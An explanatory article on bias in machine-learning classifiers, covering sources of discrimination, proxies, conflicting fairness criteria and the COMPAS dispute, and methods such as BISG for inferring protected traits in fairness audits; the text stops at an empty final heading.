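# Reducing bias in machine learning through data collection and bias detection, and who decides what counts as fair

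## How a learned classifier comes to discriminate

A classifier is a computer program that sorts cases into classes, such as emails into "spam" or "not spam" and job applicants into "invite" or "reject". In machine learning, the program derives its sorting rule from past cases whose answers somebody has recorded, instead of using a rule written by hand. Employers, banks, hospitals and welfare offices use such programs to help decide whom to interview, whom to lend to, whom to treat and whose claim to investigate.

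Algorithmic bias usually means the tendency of some classifiers to produce worse results for one group of people than for another. It becomes a legal concern when the groups differ in a protected trait, a characteristic such as race, sex, age or disability on which the law forbids discrimination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* traces much of the research to a 2016 dispute over COMPAS, a program that many US states and localities use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news site ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly marked Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Classifiers are now common in hiring too. Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, writes that many American workers apply for jobs through AI screeners.

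### Learning from past cases

Suppose a company wants a program to screen job applications and gathers the files of several thousand past and present employees. Each file holds variables, the facts the program can use to make predictions: years of experience, degree, test score, and distance from home to the office. Each file also holds a recorded outcome, the answer the program learns to predict, such as a manager's rating of "good" or "not good". Managers can misjudge people, so the recorded outcome can be wrong.

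In a simple model, every variable has a weight, and an employee's score is the weighted sum of their variables. Training starts with arbitrary weights. The program repeatedly compares the scores with the recorded outcomes and adjusts the weights to reduce the total error, until the error stops falling. Nobody tells the program which variables matter, and it can't check whether the ratings are accurate. In *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, Barocas and Selbst (2015) explained to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces laws against workplace discrimination, that a computer has to take its training examples as ground truth.

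A score is a number, say between 0 and 1, but the company needs a yes or a no. So somebody sets a decision threshold, perhaps 0.6, and the program selects everyone who scores above it. Lowering the threshold lets in more good candidates but also more bad ones. Where to set it depends on whether the company thinks it is worse to reject a good candidate or to select a bad one, which training data can't determine.

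### The errors of one hiring screener

Suppose the finished screener sorts 1,000 applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B, and we know which of them are actually qualified.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qualified | 500 | 200 |
| Qualified and selected | 400 | 160 |
| Unqualified but selected | 100 | 40 |
| Selection rate | 500 of 1,000 = 50% | 200 of 1,000 = 20% |
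| False positive rate | 100 of 500 = 20% | 40 of 800 = 5% |
| False negative rate | 100 of 500 = 20% | 40 of 200 = 20% |
| Precision | 400 of 500 = 80% | 160 of 200 = 80% |

A group's base rate is the share of its members who have the outcome in question, here 50% in group A and 20% in group B. The selection rate is the share of all applicants whom the screener selects. The false positive rate is the share of unqualified applicants whom it selects, and the false negative rate is the share of qualified applicants whom it rejects. Precision is the share of selected applicants who are qualified. People often confuse the false positive rate with the share of selections that are wrong. In group A both are 20%, but in group B the screener wrongly selects 40 of the 800 unqualified applicants, a false positive rate of 5%, while those 40 are 20% of the applicants it selects.

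A gap is the difference between the groups on one measure. This screener has no gap in its false negative rate, since a qualified applicant has an 80% chance of selection in either group. It has no gap in precision either, so selected applicants are equally likely to be qualified whether they come from group A or group B. But an unqualified applicant from group A is four times as likely to be selected as one from group B, and the groups' selection rates differ by 30 percentage points. Whether the screener is fair therefore depends on the measure used, and when base rates differ, an imperfect classifier cannot equalize every measure at once.

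### Four sources of discrimination

The gaps in the table can come from four different faults, often in combination. The table doesn't show which faults are responsible, and they require different repairs.

One cause of discrimination is a shortage of examples. The fewer examples a program has from a group, the less certain the rule it learns for that group. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, imagine an engineer whose smile detector has a higher false negative rate for women. She adds pictures of women until there are as many as there are of men, and the detector improves. Lorch and Streitbörger (2026), in *Ein neues Gesetz für gestern*, blame such a shortage for the case of a Black courier whose delivery company locked him out of his work account after its face check failed to recognise him. Employers' records can have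 the same shortage, since a company that rarely hired older people has few older employees to learn from. Barocas and Selbst point out that if the older people who do well there have different credentials from the many younger ones, the program is unlikely to learn what those credentials are worth. Even a perfectly representative sample may contain too few people from a small group, because a group that makes up 5% of the population makes up only 5% of the sample.

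Variables can also carry less information about one group than about another. Employers rely heavily on the reputation of an applicant's university, which Barocas and Selbst describe as a poor guide to job skills. Members of some protected groups graduate from famous universities at lower rates, so reputation does little to distinguish the more able applicants in those groups from the less able. *An exploration of algorithmic discrimination in data and classification* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with two women and two men. One woman and one man have the favourable outcome, so the records show no gap between the sexes. But the only available variable, a performance score, is high for the successful woman and low for everybody else, including the successful man. A program that follows the score selects one of the women and neither of the men, without using gender. Adding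 more people to the data would not help if the score tracked success no better among them. An employer would need another variable, such as a sample of each applicant's work, which costs more to collect than the name of a university.

A classifier can also learn to discriminate from prejudice in the recorded outcomes. Suresh and Guttag describe an engineer whose model learns from human ratings to predict whether job candidates are suitable. The model marks women as suitable much less often than men. He collects many more records of women but sees no change, because the new ratings come from the same kind of raters. Barocas and Selbst mention an employer that has consistently rejected graduates of women's colleges or historically Black colleges; a program that learns from those decisions may learn to reject them too. Greater accuracy does not prevent this. Liu and colleagues prove that a model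 that makes no errors on its records reproduces exactly the gap between groups in those records.

Finally, the model or the target may suit one group better. Doctors use a blood measure called HbA1c to diagnose and monitor diabetes, and Suresh and Guttag cite studies suggesting that its levels differ in complex ways across ethnic groups and between the sexes. A single model for all patients may therefore fit no group well, even if the data contain equal numbers from each. When the numbers are unequal, the model tends to fit the larger group better, because training reduces the total error. If the data contain 950 past cases from group A and 50 from group B, a change to the weights that raises accuracy by 2 percentage points in A and lowers it by 30 points in B removes 19 errors and adds 15. Training keeps this change because the total number of errors falls.

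The target is the quality the company has decided to predict. A "good employee" could be one with high sales, few absences or a long stay, and each definition may favour a different set of people. Barocas and Selbst stress that reasonable people will disagree about which definition is right, and that a company that ignores the effects on protected groups when choosing one can hardly avoid them later.

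### Why deleting the trait does not help

A classifier can discriminate even when its data has no column for sex or race, because other variables can act as proxies for those traits. *Fairness in AI* (2024) lists height and maternity leave as proxies for sex, and place of residence as a proxy for race. If the recorded outcomes favour men, a program without a column for sex can use such proxies to reach much the same decisions. Researchers call leaving out the protected trait "fairness through unawareness". COMPAS met that standard, since race was not among the inputs to its predictions.

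In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) removed the protected trait from seven well-known data sets and trained a second program to guess it from the remaining data. They measured the program's accuracy by AUC, the chance that it correctly ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The results ranged from 0.68 for race in US census data on employment to 0.998 for sex in chest X-rays, which have no column for sex that could be deleted.

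Bias is also hard to remove from text. *Value Sensitive Design for Fair Online Recruitment* (2025) warns that deleting every word related to a protected trait from a CV, or replacing those words with neutral ones, may not remove the bias. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, can make racist associations from dialect alone.

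One could also delete the proxies. Prince and Schwarcz argue in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* that the program then merely uses less intuitive ones, but that seems too sweeping as a general rule. When Ceccon and colleagues removed the strongest proxy for marital status from a data set on incomes, the gaps shrank a great deal. When they did the same for race in the employment data, where the proxies were weak to begin with, the gaps barely changed.

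Proxies for a protected trait are harder to deal with when they also predict the outcome, as many do. Evolv, which built software to forecast which employees would quit, found that distance from home to work was among the best predictors. It dropped the variable because residential segregation ties distance to race, though Barocas and Selbst note that other companies kept using it. They see no obvious way to decide how closely a variable must correlate with a protected trait before it becomes a concern. The US Supreme Court faced a similar question in 1979. Almost all veterans were men, but the Court declined to treat veteran status as a proxy for sex, partly because the non-veterans included both men and women.

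Deleting such variables can even do harm. A diabetes model with no variable for ethnicity or sex cannot adjust for differences in what HbA1c means from patient to patient. A company that keeps no record of who belongs to which group cannot fill in the table above.

### Unequal treatment and unequal effects

The law distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination, which US lawyers call disparate treatment and disparate impact. Direct discrimination means treating people differently because of a protected trait, as when a screener subtracts points from applicants for being women, or an employer deliberately picks proxies to keep women out. Indirect discrimination concerns a neutral rule with unequal effects. As Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* summarises it, liability can arise under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 when a neutral employment practice disproportionately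 harms a protected class. Plaintiffs do not have to prove intent in such cases.

If the screener in the table has no variable for group membership and its owner meant no harm, a claim of disparate treatment would probably fail. A disparate impact claim would begin with the selection rates of 50% and 20%. The employer may answer that the screener measures something the job requires, and the applicant may then reply that another method would serve the employer as well with less harm to group B. Barocas and Selbst think this procedure works better against inaccurate models than accurate ones. If the screener does predict performance, the employer has a good defence, even if unequal schooling or earlier discrimination explains why fewer people in group B are qualified.

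The two prohibitions also conflict. Cofone argues in *Algorithmic Discrimination Is an Information Problem* that an employer must ignore the protected trait to avoid disparate treatment but must consider it to avoid disparate impact. In June 2026, the U.S. Justice Department issued an opinion that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional because they pressured employers to discriminate by race. Epstein Becker Green notes that the opinion binds only the EEOC and does not change the statute.

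### The proposed remedy and what it assumes

To reduce bias, developers, standards bodies and legislators all tend to propose training on more data, or on data that better represent the population, and running algorithms that detect bias. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, requires both in high-risk uses such as hiring.

Collecting data changes who is in the files but not what they contain about each person. Suresh and Guttag point out that this approach assumes the variables and recorded outcomes are already close to what the developer wants to measure. That was true of the smile detector but not of the candidate ratings. Ceccon and colleagues tested the point on census records from 1994, with a model that predicts who earns more than $50,000. Trained on the full data, the model missed high-earning women more often than high-earning men, by 8 percentage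 points. The gap rose to 21 points when the researchers removed every woman from the training data, and also when they put the women back but falsely marked one in five of the high earners among them as low earners. Removing the disadvantaged group widened this gap significantly in only two of the eight combinations of data set and trait that they tried.

Bias detection means filling in the table for a real classifier and looking for gaps. The tester needs to know each person's group, have decided which rows ought to match, and trust the recorded outcomes in the test data. Those outcomes usually come from the same source as the training data. If managers underrated qualified people from group B in both, the test counts the screener's rejection of those people as correct, and the measured gap in the false negative rate can be zero.

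## Choosing a fairness criterion before testing

A fairness criterion specifies which measure must be equal, or nearly equal, across groups. The hiring screener in the table above has the same false negative rate and the same precision in both groups, so its vendor could report that it is fair on both measures. A rejected applicant from group B could point to the unequal selection rates instead, and both would be describing the screener accurately. Unless someone chooses the criterion before the test, the result depends on which measure the report's writer picks.

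Meding and Hagendorff (2023), in *Fairness Hacking*, describe how a dishonest developer could exploit the freedom to choose a fairness metric after testing. They trained a classifier on a US survey of medical spending to predict how much care patients would use, then compared Black and white patients on twelve fairness metrics. Eight indicated bias against Black people and four indicated bias against white people. A developer who wanted either result could report only a metric that supports it.

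A tester can also keep the same metric and choose which groups to compare to get a favorable result. The survey data contain 134 yes-or-no attributes, and with so many comparisons some gaps will look significant by chance. On one metric, the gap by race was 12 percentage points, which was statistically significant when Meding and Hagendorff treated it as the only comparison but not when they corrected for all 134. The correction guards against false alarms, but a company could abuse it to hide a real gap by testing many irrelevant attributes alongside race. Meding and Hagendorff advise developers to name the metric and the groups in advance and give reasons for them, as scientists do when they register a study before collecting data. A draft EU standard would also require developers to justify the choice.

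### What each criterion protects

Demographic parity requires equal selection rates. It does not use recorded outcomes, so a company can apply it even when it distrusts its managers' ratings, and it protects a group's share of jobs or loans. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers it well suited to hiring and university admissions but hard to justify for predicting crime. Demographic parity can hurt qualified members of the group with the higher base rate. The screener in the example selects 700 people. If the company had to take 350 from each group, even a perfect screener would turn away 150 qualified applicants from group A and accept 150 unqualified ones from group B. Demographic parity also permits carelessness, since a company could choose group A on merit and group B by lot.

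Equal false negative rates, which researchers also call equal opportunity, give a qualified applicant the same chance of being selected in either group. The screener already meets this criterion. But the criterion ignores unqualified applicants, which is a weakness where a wrong selection does harm. A bank could equalize its false negative rates by lending to almost everybody in one group, and the borrowers who could not repay would end up in debt.

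Equalized odds requires equal false positive rates as well as equal true positive rates. When a positive prediction means a fraud investigation or a night in jail, this protects innocent members of one group from a higher risk of false suspicion. But meeting the criterion often requires a different standard for each group, and according to the abstract of a talk by Sharad Goel in *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*, requiring equal error rates can harm the groups it should protect. For example, a bank that raised one group's false positive rate to match another's would make more loans to people in that group who could not repay them.

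Equal precision, or predictive parity, means that a positive mark is right equally often in every group. An employer can then trust a selection from group B as much as one from group A, and colleagues have no grounds to suspect that people from group B were selected on easier terms. But precision concerns only the people selected. If the screener picked 10 applicants from group B, 8 of them qualified, its precision there would still be 80%, even though it had rejected 192 of the group's 200 qualified applicants.

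Calibration within groups applies to scores, before anyone sets a threshold. For example, 70% of the people in each group with a score of 0.7 should turn out to have the outcome. A weaker version requires only that the percentage for each score be the same in every group, whatever it is. Fleisher, in *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, imagines a college that scores its applicants from 1 to 10. If 70% of the men with a score of 7 go on to graduate but only 60% of the women with that score do, the admissions committee has a reason to prefer men to women with the same score, which it would not have if the scores were calibrated.

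Even a very crude score can be calibrated. A program that gave every member of group B a score of 0.2 would be calibrated for that group, because 20% of its members are qualified, but it would reject them all at a threshold of 0.6. Fleisher also notes that ordinary training often produces calibrated scores without anyone aiming for them, so these scores tend to reflect any disparities in the data.

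In 2012, Dwork and colleagues proposed individual fairness, which requires that similar people receive similar scores. *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition* (Eva, 2024) contrasts it with the criteria for groups. Somebody defines a distance between any two applicants, and their scores may differ by no more than that distance allows. This protects a person from losing out to a near-identical rival, but the protection depends on how the distance is defined. If it includes the reputation of an applicant's university, an able graduate of an obscure college counts as unlike an equally able graduate of a famous one, and the company can treat them differently without violating the criterion.

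### Why the criteria conflict

Chouldechova found the conflict by writing one measure in terms of the others. Take a group of N people with base rate p. It contains N × p actual positives, and the classifier finds a share 1 − FNR of them, where FNR is the false negative rate. Precision determines how many false positives come with these correct selections. At a precision of 80% there is one for every four, and in general there are (1 − precision)/precision for each. Dividing the false positives by the N × (1 − p) actual negatives gives the false positive rate, FPR:

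FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − FNR)

The screener has a precision of 80% and a false negative rate of 20% in both groups, so the last two factors are 0.25 and 0.8. The first factor is 0.5/0.5 = 1 in group A and 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 in group B, which makes the false positive rates 20% and 5%.

The company cannot close that gap without creating another. If it raised group B's false positive rate to 20% and kept the same 160 correct selections, it would also select 160 of the 800 unqualified applicants. Precision, the share of selected applicants who are qualified, would then fall from 80% to 50% in group B. If it instead lowered group A's false positive rate to 5%, it could select only 25 unqualified applicants from that group. To keep precision at 80%, it could select only 100 qualified applicants and would have to reject the other 400.

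Chouldechova's theorem follows from the equation. If precision is equal across groups and base rates differ, the false positive and false negative rates cannot both be equal. The conflict disappears when base rates are equal, and also when prediction is perfect, because there are then no errors to distribute. (Strictly, the equation also allows a classifier that misses some positives but never produces a false positive, which is seldom a realistic option.)

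Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar theorem about scores. They consider three conditions: calibration within groups, the same average score across groups for actual positives, and the same average score across groups for actual negatives. A score can meet all three only if base rates are equal or prediction is perfect.

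The running example shows how the proof works. If a score is calibrated, its average in each group equals the base rate, 0.5 in group A and 0.2 in group B. Suppose qualified applicants average x and unqualified applicants average y in both groups. Half of group A is qualified, so 0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5. A fifth of group B is qualified, so 0.2x + 0.8y = 0.2. The only solution is x = 1 and y = 0, so every qualified applicant scores 1 and every unqualified applicant scores 0. The argument doesn't depend on how the scores were produced, so it applies to human interviewers as much as to programs.

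### How far small tolerances help

Few teams need exact equality. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version of their theorem, in which a score that nearly meets all three conditions must come close to one of the two exceptions. How close has to be worked out in practice, and teams may be able to get nearer to meeting all three conditions than the word "impossible" suggests.

Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, counted the combinations of precision, false positive rate and false negative rate that two groups can have when small gaps between the groups are acceptable. On their grid of values, 3,640 combinations were possible with no tolerance and 199,314 with a tolerance of 10 percentage points. With a tolerance of 5 points, they found many possible combinations as long as the groups' base rates differed by less than 20 points.

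They then searched five real data sets for selections of people that would keep all three gaps small. In US employment data, where the base rates were 44% for women and 49% for men, such a selection existed however many people they chose. In Ukrainian exam data on German, where the base rates were 27% for rural students and 9% for urban students, they found none of any size. Small differences in base rates are harder to accommodate when the outcome is rare, and they also found no such selection for the Ukrainian-language exam, where the rates were only 4% for female students and 11% for male students.

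Bell and colleagues knew people's outcomes when selecting them, so they showed that suitable selections exist, but whether a classifier could find them from the variables it has remains open. A tolerance can also still be demanding. In the hiring example, with equal precision and a false negative rate of 20% in both groups, the screener would need a precision of about 92% to bring the gap in false positive rates down to 5 points. Bell and colleagues also prove that base rates differ at least as much between subgroups, such as those that combine race and sex, as between the larger groups they make up, which can make a tolerance harder to meet. The tolerance also needs to be fixed before testing, because a tester could otherwise adjust it afterwards.

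Some philosophers have tried to weaken the criteria instead. Base rate tracking, for example, requires differences between the groups' average scores to reflect differences between their base rates. *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* (Stewart, Eva and colleagues, 2024) shows that this criterion is weaker than calibration but still conflicts with equalized odds outside trivial cases. *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms* (Nielsen and Stewart, 2024) proposes a criterion called Spanning, which also follows from calibration but is compatible with equalized odds. Compatibility alone is a weak reason to adopt a criterion, though, because a company would still have to explain whom the criterion protects.

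### The dispute over COMPAS

These theorems grew out of the argument about COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how its reporters obtained the 2013 and 2014 scores of people in Broward County, Florida, and matched them to later criminal records. They counted a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending, and a new arrest within two years as reoffending. Unlike in hiring, a positive prediction here counts against the person, so the people with a grievance are the false positives, those wrongly predicted to reoffend.

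| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 1,901 of 3,696 = 51% | 966 of 2,454 = 39% |
| False positive rate | 805 of 1,795 = 45% | 349 of 1,488 = 23% |
| False negative rate | 532 of 1,901 = 28% | 461 of 966 = 48% |
| Precision | 1,369 of 2,174 = 63% | 505 of 854 = 59% |

ProPublica based its charge of bias on the two error rates. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, pointed to precision, which was about the same for both groups. In its *Response to ProPublica*, published under its later name, equivant, the company "unequivocally rejects" the finding of racial bias. Other researchers defended COMPAS by arguing that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate. Chouldechova checked these claims on ProPublica's data and found that both sides had their facts right. Calibration and precision were roughly equal across the two groups,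 but error rates differed widely, even with a stricter cut-off for "high risk".

The equation accounts for much of the disagreement but probably not all of it. If COMPAS had had the same precision and false negative rate for white defendants as it had for Black defendants, the difference in base rates alone would have produced false positive rates of 45% for Black defendants and 27% for white defendants. So Northpointe could fairly say that equal precision forces some gap. But if differences of up to 5 percentage points are acceptable, the equation also permits a program that flags about half of the reoffenders in each group, with a precision of 65% for Black and 60% for white defendants and false positive rates of 29% and 24%. It may not be possible to build such a program from the available variables.

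The conflict does not depend on the exact percentages, which deserve some caution because *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found an important error in how ProPublica put together its two-year data.

### Is one criterion correct?

If the criteria conflict, some of them may have nothing to do with fairness. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), the philosopher Brian Hedden examines eleven criteria for groups and argues that fairness requires none of them, except possibly calibration.

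A single fair predictor with unequal false positive rates is enough to show that fairness does not require those rates to be equal. The same reasoning applies to each of the other criteria.

Since people will argue about whether any real predictor is fair, Hedden makes one up. Each person receives a random coin labeled with its true probability of landing heads, which varies from coin to coin. Each person is then randomly assigned to one of two rooms, and a program has to predict whose coin will land heads. It uses the label as the score and predicts heads if the label is above 0.5. Hedden's next premise is that this program is perfectly fair to the people in both rooms, because it ignores the rooms and relies on the one fact that matters, and no other program could be expected to predict as well.

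The remaining premise can be checked with arithmetic. Suppose Room 1 has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125, while Room 2 has 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads as often as their labels imply, each room gets 10 heads among its 20 people, so the base rates are equal. If we predict heads for every label above 0.5, the false positive rate is 30% in Room 1 and 40% in Room 2. The false negative rates are 10% and 40%, precision is 75% and 60%, and the selection rates are 60% and 50%. All ten criteria other than calibration fail. Room 2 gets more wrong predictions because its coins are closer to 0.5 and therefore harder to predict.

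Hedden concludes that a fair program can violate any of the ten criteria, but accepts that a violation can be evidence of unfairness and that people can use a fair prediction unfairly.

Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, accept the logic but deny that it applies to programs like COMPAS. We can estimate a coin's chance of landing heads by tossing it many times, but we cannot repeatedly release the same defendant to see how often they reoffend, so a program has to estimate that risk from what other people did. Viganò and colleagues think this raises a moral issue that coins do not, because people have some claim to be treated as individuals. Equal error rates might therefore be necessary for fairness when predictions rest on other people's data, even if they are not necessary for coins.

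Hedden can partly answer this by using any calibrated program in the example, including one that predicts reoffending from other people's records, as long as people still go into the two rooms at random. The program's error rates may then differ between the rooms, but it would be odd to say the program wrongs people for being in Room 2.

The random rooms seem to me the weaker spot in the argument, if one wants to apply it to race or sex.

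Hedden concedes that rooms, unlike race, have no history of oppression and no influence on people's coins. The label in the example also contains everything anyone could know about a coin, but employers rarely have such complete information about applicants. If group B gets more wrong predictions because a company relies on university reputation and never asks for a sample of work, the company could reduce those errors by asking for one. Lazar and Stone, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, call a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its owner could improve it without unreasonably worsening predictions for others. The coin program is not unfair by this principle, because nobody could improve the predictions in Room 2.

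Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, criticizes calibration, the one criterion that Hedden does not reject. Hu disputes the usual argument for it, that a calibrated score means the same thing for everybody. Each person belongs to many groups, and only a perfect predictor is calibrated for all of them, because for any other predictor one can define a group that contains only the people it got wrong.

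The problem arose in practice with COMPAS, whose scores were roughly calibrated by race. ProPublica found that 61% of men rated high-risk reoffended within two years, compared with 48% of women. Calibration by race therefore does little to help a judge interpret a Black woman's high score. Checking calibration can still be useful, because a judge who knows that the score overstates women's risk can allow for it. But somebody has to decide which groups to check, because the criterion doesn't specify them.

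Fleisher's conclusion best fits these arguments. He holds that no criterion is necessary or sufficient for fairness, but that a violation can be evidence of unfairness, and how strong that evidence is depends on what else people know about the case. Everybody can see the innocent explanation for the gap in the coin example, whereas somebody has to look for one in the case of a hiring program. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, is more sceptical and thinks that the statistical properties of algorithms are only loosely connected to what happens to people. That is a good reason to start with what happens to people when choosing a criterion.

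### Who bears each error, and why base rates differ

A team can start by asking what a positive prediction does to the person who gets it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical case in which officials use COMPAS to offer helpful services rather than to decide who stays in jail. Black defendants would still have the higher false positive rate, but a false positive would now bring them help they didn't need, and the people with a grievance would be those wrongly passed over. A gap in false positive rates is therefore more worrying for jail decisions, while a gap in false negative rates is more worrying for services or jobs. In lending, both errors can hurt the applicant, so there is reason to check both rates.

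To quantify the harm, Chouldechova considers a simple policy under which everyone rated high-risk gets a longer penalty than everyone else. The average difference in penalty between two groups is the extra penalty multiplied by the difference in the share of each group rated high-risk. If the rating added 100 days in jail, ProPublica's figures imply that, among defendants who would not have reoffended, Black defendants would serve about 21 days more on average than white defendants.

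The same error can also harm one group more than another. Bail that is too high, for example, burdens people with little money more. Long (2020) argues in *Fairness in machine learning* against equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Long's view, decisions should give equal weight to the harm that errors do to each group, and the decision threshold should differ where that harm differs. An American employer who set different thresholds by race or sex would risk a claim of disparate treatment.

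The team also has to ask why the base rates differ. Sometimes the reason has nothing to do with injustice. Breast cancer is far more common in women than in men, so demographic parity makes no sense there. A program that flagged both sexes equally often would alarm healthy men or miss sick women. In other cases the difference may exist only in the records, because managers underrated one group. This makes error rates and precision computed from those records unreliable, but it doesn't affect selection rates.

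The hardest case is a difference that is real but results from past injustice. Suppose that fewer people in group B are qualified because their schools were worse. Equal precision and calibration then carry the effects of those schools into the hiring decision. Demographic parity does not, but it puts the burden of correcting a wrong that others committed on the company and some qualified applicants from group A. Hedden suggests that the best response may sometimes be to leave the prediction unchanged and address the injustice elsewhere, for example through reparations or the tax code. That is sensible advice for a legislature, but a hiring team cannot change the tax code, and if nobody else acts, choosing calibration means accepting that group B will get fewer of the jobs. Surveys of which criterion people prefer can inform the decision, but the team still needs to find out why its own base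 rates differ, and it cannot learn that from the records of who was qualified.

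## Obtaining data on race, sex and other protected traits

To compare error rates or selection rates across groups, a tester needs group data, meaning records of each person's protected group. A few bias tests work without group data, but most require it, and many organisations have none. A bank may know a customer's income but not their ethnicity, because the law forbids asking or because nobody thought to ask.

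### Asking people

The most direct way to get group data is to ask people. Researchers usually judge other methods against people's own answers about race, ethnicity or religion. Those answers are not always the right measure, though, because a manager who discriminates reacts to how an applicant looks or sounds, which may differ from what the applicant would tick on a form.

Asking also costs little, because an employer can simply attach a voluntary form to the application. The employer can store the answers where nobody who makes hiring decisions can see them. The main difficulty is that some people won't answer, and they may differ from those who do. Suppose the screener selects 50% of group A and 200 of the 1,000 applicants in group B. Everyone in group A answers, but only 500 people in group B do, including 150 of those selected. Group B's selection rate then appears to be 30% instead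 of 20%, and the gap with group A appears to be 20 percentage points instead of 30.

If a company asks applicants about their race, sex or other protected traits after its decision, those it rejected have little reason to answer. Asking before the decision avoids that problem, but applicants who expect discrimination may then decline to answer because they can't check who will read the form.

### Inferring race from names and addresses

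Where nobody has asked, testers often guess. The standard American method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG. It starts from the racial make-up of the people who share a surname and adjusts it for where the person lives. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, give the formula for the probability that somebody with surname s who lives in area g belongs to group r:

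P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / [sum of P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′) over all groups r′]

Here P(r | s) is the share of people with surname s who belong to group r, and P(g | r) is the share of the country's members of group r who live in area g. Both come from the census.

According to the Census Bureau's *Hispanic Surnames Rise in Popularity* (2017), more than 87% of Americans named Washington are Black. For simplicity, we can use 87% and treat the other 13% as white. Suppose an applicant named Washington lives in a suburb that is home to 1 in every 100,000 Black Americans and 10 in every 100,000 white Americans. Multiplying the name and area figures gives 0.87 × 1 = 0.87 for Black and 0.13 × 10 = 1.3 for white, so the probability that the applicant is Black is 0.87/(0.87 + 1.3), or 40%. If the two area figures were swapped, the probability would be about 99%.

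The formula assumes that, within a racial group, people's surnames are unrelated to where they live. Xin and colleagues point out that relatives who share a surname often live near one another, which violates the assumption.

BISG costs very little, because the census tables and the software are public, but its accuracy depends heavily on the group. In *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US regulator for consumer lending, tested the method on mortgage applicants, whose race lenders do record. The CFPB first had to drop 12% of 216,798 applications, nearly all because the surname was not on the census list. Among the rest, BISG had an AUC of 0.95 for Black applicants but only 0.68 for Native Americans (0.5 is no better than guessing).

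Many testers then turn the probabilities into labels with a cut-off. In the CFPB's sample, 11,073 applicants reported being Hispanic. A cut-off of 80% would label only 8,314 applicants as Hispanic, and 1,084 of them were not Hispanic.

### How wrong labels change the measured gap

*STRATA* (2025) puts BISG's overall accuracy in the low to mid 80s in percentage terms. The hiring screener shows why that isn't accurate enough for measuring a gap. Suppose a tester labels 1,000 applicants as group A and 1,000 as group B, and 150 people under each label belong to the other group. If those errors are unrelated to who gets selected, the selection rate is 0.85 × 50% + 0.15 × 20% = 45.5% among people labelled A and 24.5% among people labelled B. The measured gap is 21 points, although the true gap is 30.

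Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai (2026), in *ℓBISG*, derive the general rule for two groups within one area:

measured gap = true gap × (1 − a − b)

Here a is the share of people labelled A who belong to group B, and b is the share of people labelled B who belong to group A. In the example both are 0.15, so the tester sees 70% of the gap. The rule assumes that the outcome doesn't depend on the name once group and area are known.

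Across a whole city, BISG's mistakes are probably related to selection, because it relies on addresses. It tends to label people from group B who live in mostly-A neighbourhoods as A. If those neighbourhoods are richer and the screener favours their residents, the people still labelled B are those who were least likely to be selected. Suppose the screener selects 75 of the 150 applicants from group B whom the tester mislabels, but only 15 of the 150 mislabelled applicants from group A. The labels are exactly as accurate as before, but the measured gap between the groups is now larger than the real one.

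| | Selection rate, labelled A | Selection rate, labelled B | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 50% | 20% | 30 points |
| 15% wrong, unrelated to selection | 45.5% | 24.5% | 21 points |
| 15% wrong, linked to neighbourhood | 56% | 14% | 42 points |

Xin and colleagues cite two studies of mortgage data in which inferred race exaggerated disparities, and a later study of small-business loan approvals in which it understated them. According to *STRATA*, the errors in that later study biased the measured approval gaps by up to 43%.

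A tester can reduce the damage by keeping the probabilities instead of forcing each person into a group. Chasalow and colleagues compared the two methods on Florida's voter records, which include self-reported race. Assigning every voter to the likeliest group overstated the white share by 5.8 percentage points, while averaging the probabilities understated it by 1.4 points. But using probabilities does not remove the link between neighbourhood and outcome. Xin and colleagues describe earlier work showing that names and addresses alone generally cannot determine the exact size of a gap, only a range of values it might have. A tester who reports a single figure from inferred race is claiming more than the data support, unless they can defend the extra assumptions behind it.

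BISG also needs a table of names by race, which few countries have. Chasalow and colleagues replaced the table with lists of typical names, which a language model can write. They obtained accurate probabilities for religious sect from Lebanese voter records. Their method could help auditors in many countries without such tables, but it could also help someone infer the race or religion of people on a list in order to harm them.

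### Keeping the answers away from the company

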